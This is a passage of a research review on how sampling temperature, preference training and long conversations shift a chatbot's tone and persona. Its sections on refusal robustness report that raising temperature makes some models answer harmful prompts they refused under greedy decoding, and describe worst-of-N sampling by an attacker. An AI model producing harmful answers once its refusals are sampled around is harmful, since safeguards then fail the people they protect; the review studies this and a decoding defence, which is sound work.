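Other questionnaire studies found little change. *RealBehavior* (2023) gave two long Big Five questionnaires to three early OpenAI models, text-davinci-001 to 003, at five temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Temperature had minimal influence on the scores, but the method made this likely. Above zero, the study asked each question four times and took the most common answer. Since temperature never changes which token is most probable, taking the most common answer tends to give the same result at every setting, and it discards the variation among the four answers.

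A later study, *EMNLP* (2025), used a different, six-trait personality questionnaire to test models playing a teacher. Scores stayed broadly stable across temperatures, with mild changes in honesty-humility and conscientiousness.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares the emotions that models and people consider appropriate to express. Changing the temperature produced some statistically significant differences in the ratings, but nearly all were trivially small. Many prompts got almost the same rating, such as 4 or 5, at every temperature. With enough ratings, a statistical test can detect differences too small for users to notice.

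The most useful of these experiments, in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), compares the effects of temperature and context directly. Researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to choose between pairs of countries on six traits, in five deployment contexts. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 moved a country by an average of about half a place or less in a ranking of fifteen. Preferences still differed between contexts at every temperature. At the lower settings, 25 to 31 of the 60 comparisons between contexts were significant, compared with 22 at 1.0, so less random sampling made the effect of context slightly easier to detect.

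### Style in longer texts

Questionnaire answers are a number or a letter, so they contain almost no style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) studied prose in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of human-written texts, asked for a continuation in the same style, and compared it with what the human author had written next. They counted features such as pronouns and past-tense verbs to score each English text on six dimensions, one of which runs from involved, conversational writing to dense, informational writing. They used eight dimensions for Czech.

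The study found no systematic difference in style between temperatures 0 and 1 in either language. In English, a model usually had a similar stylistic profile at both settings. Changing the system prompt affected style far more. With the long system prompt that ChatGPT had used in November 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's English style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under a short prompt.

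This is good evidence against a large general shift, but Milička and colleagues used a rough test, judging the effect of temperature by which profiles clustered together, and some results didn't fit. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had similar profiles at a temperature of 1 but not at 0. When GPT-3.5 Turbo continued a text without chat formatting, it imitated human style very well at 1 but ranked second to last at 0. In Czech, texts generated at the same temperature often clustered together, so temperature may have had some effect.

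Some models repeated one Czech sentence or paragraph endlessly at a temperature of 0, and the researchers left those out. So the comparison omits the cases where temperature mattered most. It also averages over many texts, so it would not show whether a model's formality varied more at the higher temperature if the average stayed the same.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, looked for features that distinguish AI writing from human writing. As a check, they generated documents from the same prompts with Llama-3.1-8B at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Variety of vocabulary was the most informative of 14 features at all three settings. The full feature rankings had an average correlation of 0.89 between temperatures.

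A simple classifier's accuracy at telling the AI texts from human ones also changed little, falling from 82.2% at a temperature of 0.3 to 79.5% at 1.0. The stable ranking alone wouldn't show that the style is stable, because every text could become more varied while vocabulary remained the best way to identify the AI texts. Given both results, the style that distinguishes this model's writing from human writing probably changes only a little with temperature, but none of the 14 features measures warmth or humour.

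Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, found a consistent shift in free text. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents relevant to a question and adding them to the model's context. The documents were scientific articles about COVID-19 treatments, some of which promoted drugs that health agencies had not approved. Four models answered twelve questions at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and the researchers scored how closely the answers resembled the articles in meaning and vocabulary.

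Temperature had a statistically significant effect on every similarity score, and answers generally resembled the articles least at a temperature of 0.1. But the differences were tiny. One model's scores for similarity in meaning stayed between 0.85 and 0.864, and another's between 0.84 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Salari and colleagues conclude that overly deterministic sampling "suppresses discourse transfer", but that is strong wording for a difference of about 0.01.

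The wording of the prompt mattered much more than temperature. The study's measure of effect size was between 0.16 and 0.24 for temperature and between 0.57 and 0.70 for prompt type. This difference is unsurprising because the stronger prompt described a viewpoint and told the model to reflect it. The researchers also joined many answers together before scoring them, so the result describes the average answer and doesn't show how much individual answers varied.

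### Spread between repeats and between personas

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured the spread separately. They had models play 100 different characters and answer the 30 questions of a moral psychology questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. They defined two quantities:

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers by the same persona to the same question)

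S = average, over questions, of the standard deviation between different personas' mean answers

R, moral robustness, is high when a character answers the same way each time. S, moral susceptibility, is high when the answer depends heavily on which character is assigned.

For five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, the researchers used the probabilities of the possible ratings to calculate robustness (R) and susceptibility (S) at temperatures from about 0.3 to 1.3. They checked some of the results against 50 real samples per question, and the two agreed well. As the temperature rose, robustness fell quickly and susceptibility changed more moderately.

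Robustness falls partly because of how it is defined. As the temperature approaches zero, every repeat gives the same answer and R becomes infinite. The finding about susceptibility is more informative, because it means the characters remained distinct on average even when each answered less predictably. The models' ranking by robustness also stayed the same over the whole temperature range.

A separate test covered 15 models at a temperature of 0.1. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points between repeated answers from the same character and about 0.8 between different characters' average answers. The standard deviation between repeats was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 for Grok 4, so the same temperature can produce very different amounts of variation in different models.

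These figures help explain an older result. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, asked a model each of 500 moral questions five times, either in the same words or in five paraphrases, and compared the principles behind the answers. Agreement fell as the temperature rose when the wording was identical, but hardly changed when the questions were paraphrased.

When two sources of variation are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add. With standard deviations of 0.8 points between characters and 0.1 between repeats, the combined standard deviation is about 0.8. Tripling the standard deviation between repeats to 0.3 raises the total only to about 0.85. If changes of wording likewise cause most of the disagreement between paraphrases, raising or lowering the temperature will have little effect on it.

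Bonagiri and colleagues rightly conclude that lowering the temperature will not make a model give the same answer to people who phrase a question differently, as the shop's customers will. But their inference that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model is too broad, because temperature did affect agreement between answers to identical questions.

*PICon* (2026) supports this. It tested chatbots playing assigned people by asking them the same basic questions again in a new session. Greedy decoding with a shuffled question order did not consistently make the answers more stable than sampling at a temperature of 1.0. Because the test changed both the decoding and the question order, it can't separate their effects, but it does show that removing random sampling wasn't enough to keep the characters stable.

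*Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) describes groups of agents, all copies of the same model, that were assigned personalities and had to agree on how to classify text. In all six models tested, higher temperatures made immediate agreement less likely. The effect of mixing personalities depended on the model.

Raising the temperature can't add variety that a model's probabilities lack. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used models to imitate the range of answers in human surveys. The variance of the answers rose with temperature, but when Phi-3 was told which kind of person to play, its answers remained too uniform even at high settings. If a model gives nearly all its probability to one attitude, a moderate rise in temperature will mostly produce that attitude in slightly different words.

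### Where models break down

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from the different temperature ranges they tested. Most of the studies that found a stable average tested temperatures no higher than 1.0. The collapse in Beacon occurred at 2.0, and the Big Five study combined results from 0 to 2 into a single trend.

Models start producing unusable text at different temperatures. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's models typically gave fewer than 5% garbled responses at temperatures up to 1.8, and the researchers went no higher because the rate became unacceptable. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) also found that nonsense began at about 1.8, in a simulated shopping task. The open models in *Expressing Social Emotions* did much worse. At 1.5, their text was no longer gibberish, but the researchers had to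 discard more than 70% of responses because they were in the wrong format.

The breakdown point depends on the model, any top-p limit the service applies, and the length of the reply. Small risks add up over a long reply, so a temperature that works for a questionnaire may be too high for a conversation.

Low temperatures can cause problems too, as the endless Czech paragraphs show. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, low temperatures produced almost the same answer every time to several survey questions, and high temperatures produced more invalid answers. A researcher who tests only temperatures 0 and 2 would be comparing two unusual conditions and could miss how the model behaves in between.

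### Why questionnaires may not predict conversation

Questionnaires are popular because they are easy to run and score. But they measure how a model describes itself, and a model that rates itself 5 for friendliness may still write curt replies. When a model answers with something other than a number, researchers usually discard the answer or ask again, which hides the kind of variation that a customer would notice most in a conversation.

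Questionnaire answers are also shorter than ordinary replies, usually depending on one sampled token, so one joke cannot lead to others. Raising the temperature could therefore noticeably increase the share of replies that are jokey throughout while barely changing the average rating on a humour questionnaire.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families. They inferred each model's values from its short decisions about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes food without asking, and again from long answers in which it had to put its most important arguments first. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences improved the match modestly.

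Even long answers didn't agree closely with one another when the number of arguments changed, so part of the mismatch between short and long answers may come from the method. Values also aren't the same as tone, but if a short answer is a poor guide to the values in a long one, there is little reason to trust a personality score as a guide to warmth over sixty messages. *RealBehavior*, which also checked questionnaire scores against models' descriptions of what they would do in everyday situations, concluded that psychological tests alone can't faithfully capture all humanlike behaviour in models.

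A better experiment, which none of these studies quite matches, would take a few hundred realistic messages, sample perhaps fifty replies to each at several temperatures, and have people rate the warmth of every reply. At each temperature, the average rating would show any shift in warmth, and the variation among replies to the same message would measure the spread.

### How far the results apply to current models

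Most of the findings come from models that their makers have since replaced. *RealBehavior* used the text-davinci series, which predates GPT-4. Beacon's temperature test used GPT-4o, Mixtral and Gemma 2, and the style benchmark used models from GPT-3.5 to Claude 4 Sonnet. The ideological study, published in July 2026, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2.5. The GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025, is among the newest in any of these temperature experiments.

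Tone will also vary more at higher temperatures in current models, because raising the temperature of any model gives more weight to its less likely tokens. It is less certain that their average tone would stay the same. Many newer models write out reasoning before they reply, and temperature affects that reasoning too. For example, a token sampled by chance could lead to reasoning that describes a customer as upset, which would make gentler wording more likely in everything the model writes afterward.

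Researchers can no longer repeat most of these experiments on the most capable commercial models, because providers limit the temperature. On those models, they can measure the spread only at the setting the provider chose. They can still run the full comparison on open-weight models such as Gemma 4.

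## Why training for tone can depend on one sampling setting

Developers shape a model's tone partly by scoring its replies and making the high-scoring ones more likely. They sample those replies at one setting, usually a temperature of 1, so training raises the average score of replies drawn at that setting. At another temperature, the model's replies come from a different distribution, whose average score the training did not optimise.

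The argument is sound, but we can't use it to predict how much the tone will change or whether it will get worse. We need experiments to find out, and the available ones mostly concern summaries, writing quality and refusals.

### What reward training optimises

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is:

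J = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_0)

Here x is a prompt, π is the model being trained, y is a reply sampled from π, and r is the reply's score. E is the average over prompts and sampled replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_0, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement.

Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring reply every time. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this would sacrifice variety, and that a model rewarded only for safety would tend to avoid answering at all. With the penalty, the best model still gives a range of replies:

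π*(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose 20% of the garden shop model's replies are curt before training, which is odds of 0.25. Curt replies score 0.21 lower than friendly ones, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds by exp(−2.1), or about 0.12, which lowers them to 0.031, so about 3% of replies are curt. Lowering the rate further would raise the average score, but it would raise the penalty by more.

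The average is over outputs sampled at a temperature of 1, because "sampled from π" means sampled with the model's unaltered probabilities. Temperature doesn't appear in either formula.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular alternative that skips the reward model and the sampling. It trains on a fixed set of paired replies, raising the probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one. But DPO is derived from the same objective and also uses the model's unaltered probabilities, so it too optimises the model for sampling at a temperature of 1.

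### A curt reply and a joke at other temperatures

The table shows how the 3% rate of curt replies changes when the shop changes the temperature. It also shows the rate of humour, which the shop wants in 30% of replies and gets at T = 1. Each row treats the tone as a single choice between two options, so the temperature formula applies directly.

| | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
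| Curt replies (unwanted) | 0% | 0.1% | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| Humorous replies (wanted in 30%) | 0% | 15.5% | 30% | 36% | 40% |

At T = 2, the model gives customers curt replies five times as often as it did in training. Lowering the temperature fixes the curtness but halves the humour, and greedy decoding removes the humour. A low temperature therefore shifts replies away from the trained tone and towards a plain, friendly one with no jokes.

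The shop would have got a different model if it had trained at the temperature it planned to use. A model must be curt in about 0.5% of replies at T = 1 to be curt in only 3% at T = 1.5, and it must joke in about 40% of replies at T = 1 to joke in 30% at T = 0.5.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that every message has the same 30% chance of a joke. Suppose instead that the model jokes 98% of the time with the 30% of customers who joke themselves, and 1% of the time with everyone else. Its overall rate is still 30%, but it barely changes at T = 0.5, and greedy decoding gives exactly 30%. A tone that follows clear cues in the context should change much less with temperature than one that the model produces at random.

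Real tone also builds up over many tokens, so the true figures could be larger or smaller than those in the table.

Training may also have included very few examples of the replies a model produces at high temperatures. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) trained a writing model on roughly 4,000 prompts, going through them twice and sampling eight replies to each prompt every time, for a total of about 64,000 replies. An opening with a probability of 0.1% would appear in about 64 of them, but at T = 2 it would begin about 3% of replies if only one other opening were possible. Zhao and colleagues also used a top-p of 0.9 during training. If more likely openings had a combined probability of at least 0.9, the rare one would never have appeared, and the reward model could not have scored any reply that began with it.

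### How scores change with temperature

A model can score higher at a temperature other than the one used in training. In the shop example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 nearly eliminates curt replies and so raises the average score. The penalty held the model back from its highest-scoring replies, and a lower temperature partly undoes that effect.

A low temperature can also reduce the score. Suppose a model's most likely reply is a bland apology that has a probability of 5% and scores 0.2, and the other 95% is spread over thousands of replies that each score 0.9. The average score at T = 1 is 0.865, but always choosing the most likely reply would give a score of 0.2.

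How much a model's performance depends on sampling temperature can vary with the training method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. At temperature 0, a judge preferred DPO's summaries to reference summaries in about 61% of comparisons, and PPO's in 57%. Both methods did best at that temperature, but PPO could fall to the level of the original GPT-J at high temperatures, while DPO was much less sensitive. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) compared several methods related to DPO on the same task and also found better results at lower temperatures.

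Xiong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on conversations in which people asked for help, then used a larger reward model to score replies sampled at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Every training method scored highest at 0.7. Scores were considerably lower at the other three temperatures, except that a method called RSO did about as well at 1.0 as at 0.7.

Of these studies, *Writer-R1* comes closest to testing the mismatch, because its training temperature is known to be 1.0. The 4-billion-parameter version wrote better at 0.7 and 1.0 than at lower temperatures, the reverse of the summarisation results. But Zhao and colleagues trained at only one temperature, so the result can't show whether training caused the pattern. Low temperatures encourage repetition, which may harm long creative texts more than short summaries. Separating these explanations would require training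 copies of the same model at different temperatures and checking whether the best temperature for deployment moved with the training temperature.

### The disagreement over PPO

In the DPO paper, PPO gets worse as the temperature rises. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, report the opposite on the same kind of summaries. They compared PPO, DPO and two versions of their own method at temperatures of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0. As the temperature fell, DPO improved but PPO got worse, which they say is likely because PPO trains at the default temperature of 1.0.

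These results may not conflict, because Rafailov and colleagues compared each model with fixed reference summaries, while Xu and colleagues compared the trained models with one another at each temperature. When models are compared with one another, PPO can do worse simply because the others improve.

For example, suppose that 60% of PPO's summaries and 40% of DPO's are good at T = 1, and that both figures are 65% at T = 0.25. If good summaries beat bad ones and a coin toss decides ties, PPO's win rate against DPO falls from 60% to 50%, even though its own summaries got better. *GOPO* (2026) provides another example of how little win rates can show about the effect of temperature. On one summarisation task, its new training method won an average of 55%, 55% and 56% of comparisons with an established method at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. These win rates are consistent with both methods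 improving, worsening or staying the same as the temperature rose.

The two PPO models also came from different starting models and training runs, and Xu and colleagues instructed their judge to favour shorter summaries. On a second dataset, of helpful conversations, the methods ranked in the same order at all three temperatures. So their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. I put more weight on the older result that PPO loses quality at high temperatures, because it used a fixed standard. However, that result comes from a small model that is now several years old.

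### Why the best model depends on the decoding procedure

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) formalize the mismatch argument in *InfAlign*. They describe a decoding procedure as a function that turns the model's distribution over replies into the distribution users receive. The goal is for the trained model to beat the starting model as often as possible when both use the same procedure, again with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

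They prove that for any decoding procedure, there is a modified reward that makes ordinary RLHF reach this goal. If the procedure changes probabilities smoothly, a reply's modified reward is how much the final win rate rises when the model is made slightly more likely to give that reply before decoding. This amount depends on the decoding procedure, so the best model also depends on it.

How much a rare bad reply matters depends on how replies are sampled. In best-of-N sampling, a program samples N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. In worst-of-N, an attacker samples N replies and keeps the most harmful. With N = 10, a model that is curt in 3% of its replies would almost never give a curt one under best-of-N, because all ten would have to be curt. Under worst-of-N, if the attacker were looking for curtness, the rate would be 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. A developer can therefore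 tolerate a rare bad reply in exchange for occasional excellent ones when preparing for best-of-N, but not when preparing for worst-of-N.

Temperatures above 0 change probabilities smoothly, so the same reasoning should apply to them. In the shop example, training that cuts the curt rate from 3% to 2% at T = 1 also cuts it from 9% to 7% at the deployment temperature, T = 1.5. Because the drop is twice as large in deployment, training for that temperature should penalize curtness more. The formula for the modified reward doesn't cover greedy decoding, which isn't smooth because a tiny change in probability can switch the chosen token.

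In experiments with best-of-N and worst-of-N, training for the procedure improved win rates by up to 3–8% over other methods, which suggests a modest benefit. The proof shows that the best model generally changes with temperature, but not how much a developer loses by ignoring this.

### Post-training leaves fewer options

The strongest reason to doubt a large effect is that post-training makes models much more predictable. If a model is nearly certain of almost every token, changing the temperature has little effect on what it writes.

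Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B = exp(H / N)

The branching factor is calculated from a reply's entropy, or total uncertainty, and its length in tokens. A model that always chose among twelve equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 12, and one that was always certain would have a branching factor of 1. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, post-training generally reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a reply it could reduce it from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also tended to fall as a reply went on, making the model more predictable. Yang and colleagues conclude that the lower branching factor explains why models react less to sampling settings after post-training.

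However, temperature can greatly change how often a rare tone appears even when the branching factor is small. A choice between a friendly opening at 95% and a curt one at 5% has a branching factor of about 1.2. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would increase curt openings to 12%, and raising it to 2 would increase them to 19%.

The measurements may also miss rare tones. Yang and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9 and calculated the branching factor from the tokens that remained. That rule would discard the 5% curt opening, so the choice would count as certain. Their result is good evidence that the typical reply varies little, but much weaker evidence about unlikely tokens, which a high temperature makes more common.

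Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) offer more direct counter-evidence in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained versions of LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, and tested each at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. They conclude that a higher temperature doesn't necessarily weaken a model's safeguards. The table shows how often each version answered a harmful request it should have refused, on three sets of prompts. Only the first set resembled the training data.

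| Method | Set 1, T = 0.1 → 1.0 | Set 2, T = 0.1 → 1.0 | Set 3, T = 0.1 → 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9% → 1.5% | 12.6% → 11.0% | 2.6% → 2.4% |
| PPO | 6.1% → 5.2% | 18.0% → 17.9% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| KTO | 4.5% → 4.0% | 31.2% → 28.6% | 37.1% → 34.3% |
| ORPO | 7.4% → 8.5% | 39.0% → 41.6% | 50.1% → 45.8% |

Nine of the twelve figures improved at the higher temperature. The clearest exception is PPO on the third set. If all 1,000 prompts in that set counted, the number of harmful answers rose from about 4 to 20, which is hard to attribute to chance.

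The same study did find that replies became less concise at T = 1.0. For KTO, the share of replies at least as concise as a reference answer fell by 6.1 percentage points. So a model can become wordier even when its refusal rate holds steady, and refusal rates may be a poor guide to tone.

Janiak and colleagues tested no temperature above 1.0, so we can't tell from their results whether a tone that training suppressed would return at 1.5 or 2. Previous experiments at T = 2, such as Beacon's, mostly showed some models failing to answer properly rather than a suppressed tone returning.

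### Whether training acts mostly on the first few tokens

If post-training mainly changes how replies begin, one unlucky token could matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that post-training doesn't fundamentally change a model's behaviour but steers it towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", which the starting model would already have continued predictably. In support, they found that the branching factor dropped quickly when they gave models without post-training a short opening in the assistant's style. Inserting unexpected text could raise it again. This suggests that one odd token at a high temperature might briefly reopen choices that seemed settled, including tone.

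Refusals are a good test because models have few ways of starting one. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, gave 2,650 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each prompt at T = 2. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies to refused prompts were still refusals. The lowest figure for any model on any set of prompts was 84%, for Qwen3.8-27B.

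Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38% of refused prompts got at least one coherent answer in ten tries. If every prompt had the same independent 8.1% risk on each try, the figure would be about 57%. Incoherent replies may explain part of the gap, because Howard and colleagues counted them as lost refusals but not as answers. The rest of the gap suggests that the risk is concentrated in certain prompts and that many refusals are very stable.

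Howard and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B more closely. Of its 91 refusals of harmful requests under greedy decoding, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those, or 21% of all samples, no longer matched any known refusal opening. But the model lost only about 7% of its refusals on the same benchmark at that temperature. If the two measurements are comparable, at least two-thirds of the replies without a known refusal opening still went on to refuse.

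That counts against a strong version of the first-token hypothesis. So does another of their findings, that before a model wrote anything, a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from its internal activity whether it would refuse. The opening clearly helps, but the tendency to refuse is already there and often persists after an unusual start. A warm tone might be equally resilient, or it might depend more on its opening words, since there is less reason to turn warm after a cold start than to refuse a harmful request.

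The claim that trained tone depends on the sampling setting is an inference from results on reward, writing quality, conciseness and refusal. None of these experiments trained a model for a tone at one temperature and measured that tone at others. I think the claim is very likely true of tones that training has made rare but not eliminated, and less likely to matter for a tone to which the model assigns nearly all its probability.

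### What developers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to run the model at the setting used in training. Google's advice to leave Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1.0 has this effect, although Google gives other reasons for it. But matching the temperature doesn't guarantee matching probabilities. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, note that developers usually generate replies with one program and update the model with another. Even with identical parameters, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same reply because of differences in numerical precision. An update that improves the model in the training program may therefore fail to improve the one that users get. Liang and colleagues tested their correction for this mismatch on reasoning tasks, so the size of any effect on tone is unknown.

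A developer who knows that customers will use a different temperature can sample at that temperature during training, within practical limits. *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained on pairs of replies that began with a few tokens from a stronger model and continued with samples from the model in training. The replies in a pair were too similar for the model to learn much from the difference when the temperature was too low, and the samples became less consistent with what the model would normally write when it was too high.

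When the deployment temperature is unknown, as it is for an open-weight model, a developer could train on a mixture of temperatures or compare several versions of the model at each temperature. Either approach should work for a tone the developer wants to suppress. A model that is curt in 1.1% of replies at T = 1 and 4.8% at T = 1.5 averages about 3% over the two. A developer worried about the higher figure could choose the version whose highest rate at any tested temperature is lowest, instead of the one with the lowest average.

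Training can't make a model choose a humorous tone at random in 30% of replies at both T = 0.5 and T = 1. In a choice between two options, temperature changes every rate except 0%, 50% and 100%. The shop could instead make the random choice outside the model. Its software could pick 30% of conversations at random, instruct the model to be humorous in those, and instruct it to be straightforward in the rest. If the model followed both instructions reliably, the share of humorous conversations would stay near 30% at any reasonable temperature, even under greedy decoding.

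Howard and colleagues' remedy, refusal-gated decoding, changes the sampling but not the model. For each prompt, the program first generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If they match, it continues greedily and returns the refusal. As soon as the text stops matching, the program discards it and samples a new reply at the high temperature. At T = 2, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and typically slowed other replies by only 2–4%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the model hadn't refused under greedy decoding still got an ordinary high-temperature reply.

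The method would be harder to use for tone because it relies on refusals having a small set of recognisable openings, while a warm reply can begin in thousands of ways. Even with refusals, it missed about 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy ones, though most of those prompts still got a refusal when the program sampled a reply. Across the seven models, most missed refusals began with a deflection or pushback that wasn't on its list of openings. The method also treats the greedy reply as the right one, which makes sense for refusing a dangerous request but would remove all the humour from a model that jokes in 30% of its replies.

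## How conversations pull a model away from its default persona

Temperature affects how a model draws from its probabilities. A conversation changes the probabilities themselves, which is how the garden shop's assistant could become long-winded and confiding over an afternoon while its settings and system prompt stayed the same.

Experiments have found drift in two opposite directions. A character assigned by a system prompt, such as a vampire or a student, tends to fade until the model returns to its default persona. A model that starts in its default persona can also drift away from it, especially when the conversation turns emotional or philosophical. The shop's assistant could first lose the brisk manner the shop asked for, then the professional manner its maker trained.

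### Two chatbots and a probe question

*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on assigned personas, in which two copies of Llama 2 Chat 70B talked to each other, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might require every reply to be in French, and the other might call for very joyful replies.

After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round in the transcript, replaced the partner's message with a fixed probe question, such as what a tourist does in London, and had the model answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this example by estimating how much of it was French. The probe answers never entered the conversation, so the measurement didn't affect it.

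The average score across 200 random pairs of personas fell markedly within the eight rounds. The models also began to adopt their partner's persona, although they saw only the partner's replies and not its system prompt. Scores still dropped when the partner had no assigned persona, so imitation can't fully explain the drop.

Only one of the five persona categories concerned the model's character. The others covered languages, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether models keep following instructions than about whether their tone becomes less warm.

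### Does the system prompt lose attention?

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift from the default persona came from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to combine information from earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Each of the model's many "attention heads" gives every earlier token a weight, and each head's weights add up to 1. The researchers added up the weights on the system prompt's tokens to get its share of attention, π.

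The measured share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, after the partner's text arrived. If a head spread its attention evenly, the share would instead fall with every added token, and a 200-token prompt would get 20% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2% in a context of 10,000. Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the drops, in which a model continuing its own text stays within a narrow range of internal states and text from outside widens that range. Their proof leaves out much of the network and partly relies on treating the partner's tokens as random, so it illustrates the idea more than it confirms it.

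The evidence that falling attention causes drift is weak. The published attention measurements come from one attention head in a 7-billion-parameter model, while the drift scores come from the 70-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that falling attention and drift occur together.

They also tried to correct the problem with a method called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1:

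π_new = π^k

With k = 0.5, a prompt that had 10% of the attention gets about 32%, and the weights on all other tokens shrink by about a quarter. This kept the model closer to its assigned persona. But strengthening the prompt would probably reduce drift whatever its cause, so the result is weak evidence about what caused it.

The correction also lowered the model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept personas at least as stable as two alternatives did. One alternative, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, worked better than split-softmax late in a conversation but worse early on. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. It was very effective in the first round but less so later. The shop could repeat its prompt through an ordinary API,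 but split-softmax requires access to the model's internal calculations.

### Locating the default persona inside a model

Lu and colleagues looked for the default persona in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token, rather than scoring its replies. They treated a layer's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and tried to find a direction in that space that separates the default persona from other characters.

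The researchers began with 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and paired each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 replies per role. GPT-4.1 mini labelled each reply as fully playing the role, partly playing it or not playing it, and the researchers discarded the replies that did not play the role.

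They then averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining replies, which gave one average point for each role. (Fully and partly played versions of a role got separate points.) For the default persona, they asked the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average for the default persona − average of the fully played roles

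A new reply's position is the projection of its average activations onto this axis, or how far they lie in that direction. Suppose there were only two dimensions, with the default persona at (4, 1) and the average role at (1, 1). The axis would run along the first dimension, so a reply at (2, 5) would have a position of 2, below the default's 4. Its value of 5 on the second dimension would not affect its position.

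Subtracting two averages always gives some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked whether the Assistant Axis was meaningful. They separately calculated the direction along which the roles differed most, and it was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The consultant and reviewer roles were near the default end, and the ghost and bard roles were at the other end.

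They also pushed the activations along the axis while the models were writing. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger, it normally still gave its name as Qwen. When it was also pushed away from the default persona, it said it was "Alex Carter", a software developer with over a decade of experience. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever the prompt.

The axis also affects models that have had no post-training. Pushing two such models towards the default end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists, consultants or other helpful people. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from human characters the model had already learned.

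### Coding keeps the persona in place, therapy moves it

To see how the persona moves during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user. They wrote five user backstories for each of four domains and generated 20 topics for each backstory, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain. The tested models had no system prompt.

The models stayed close to their default persona in coding and writing conversations but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. Fifteen turns may be too few to show drift in coding conversations, since *ContextEcho* (2026) found it in much longer coding sessions.

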